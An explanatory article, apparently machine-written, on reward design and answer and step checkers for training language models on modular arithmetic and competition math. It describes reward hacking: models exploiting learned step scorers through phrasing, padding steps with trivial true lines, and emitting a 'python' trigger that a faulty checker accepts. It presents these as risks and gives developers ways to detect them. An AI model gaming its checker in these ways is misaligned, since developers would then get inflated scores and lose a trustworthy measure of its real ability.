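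Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the scoring model, and judged the final steps. The rubric-trained model could therefore have learned to write in a way that Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human readers and found no sign that it favoured their model. The share of problems with at least one right answer, which doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments, also rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from learning from a stronger model.

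### The case for rewarding only answers

A learned step scorer is another imperfect checker, with all the dangers described above. The scoring model used by Mang and colleagues gave some solutions a full score of 10, and 17.6% of those were invalid. The scorer also stays fixed while the model being trained changes. Their training run lasted 200 steps, which may be too short for the model to start exploiting the scorer.

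Gupta and Joshi cite several studies in which models did learn to satisfy a step scorer. In one, 43% of the gain in reward came from phrasing and disappeared when the solutions were reworded. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on a step scorer's verdicts, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.1% to 31.2% while its training reward kept rising.

Another argument is that rewarding correct answers already favours sound reasoning, since a sound method is right on every problem and an unsound one only on some. The size of this advantage depends on the problems. For powers of 3 modulo 7, reducing the exponent modulo 6 always gives the right answer, while reducing it modulo 7 is a mistake that sometimes does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the sound method's average reward is higher by 5/6 when the exponents come from a long range, but by only 0.4 when they run from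 1 to 10. For exponents from 1 to 6, both methods are always right and earn the same reward.

Rad and colleagues show that when several ways of answering earn the same reward, training converges on the one the model used most at the start. An unsound shortcut that is already common will then become more common. The same applies to recall, because on a fixed set of problems, memorised answers earn as much reward as calculated ones.

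So the dispute depends as much on the problems as on the rewards. A generator can produce unlimited new modular problems, with exponents chosen to expose false rules, which makes answer rewards quite safe. Competition problems are few, public and often open to shortcuts, so the case for rewarding steps is much stronger there. The word-problem results of Uesato and colleagues also support rewarding steps, since right answers came with faulty steps more often in their answer-trained system.

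In modular arithmetic, a program can grade the steps without a learned scorer, but the reward still needs careful design. If the reward is the share of true lines, a model can raise its score by adding lines such as "3 ≡ 3 (mod 7)". If any false line makes the reward zero, the model's safest option is to write no steps. A program that only recomputes each line would also reward the faulty trace for 3⁴⁶. A safer reward requires a right answer and a chain of supported claims that leads to it.

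### Choices for someone building a checker

The program surrounding an agent should run the check instead of leaving the decision to the model. For a claim such as "7,240 leaves 0 modulo 19", it can test in a fraction of a second whether 19 divides 7,240. The check should use different code from the tool, because repeating the same call won't catch a permanent fault.

In guided search, a strict checker is worth using even if it rejects many good steps, as long as the model can propose enough candidates to replace them. The program should also be able to undo steps unless the checker is exact.

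Training needs the most caution, because the checker will score the model's answers thousands of times and the model will adapt to it. Exact comparison of one integer leaves very little to exploit. Before training, the developer can sample several answers to each problem from the untrained model and look for disagreements between the planned checker and a stricter one. Zhang did this with 16 samples per problem, and the result predicted well where false acceptances would occur during training. This test can miss wrongly accepted answers that the model does not yet produce, so the developer should also test the checker on empty answers, lists of all the residues and stock phrases.

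During training, the developer should record the oracle's reward beside the checker's, and stop if the checker's reward keeps rising while the oracle's doesn't. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring f and r on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since both can change. Existing methods that correct rewards for known values of f and r don't replace these checks because, according to their survey, nobody has tested those methods against a false acceptance that a model can learn to cause.

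If an exact check takes too much compute to run every time, using it part of the time can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one step in ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty checker still accepted almost everything. For remainders, the exact check takes no more compute than a faulty one, so there is no reason to check the answer any other way.

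If the reward also covers the steps, the developer should keep at least one test of the steps out of training. A model can't learn to satisfy a test that never affects its reward, so a growing gap between the training score and the score on the separate test is an early sign of exploitation. Learned step scorers are safer as a supplement to the answer check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a learned scorer only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check. This avoided the exploitation that appeared when the same kind of scorer supplied the whole reward.
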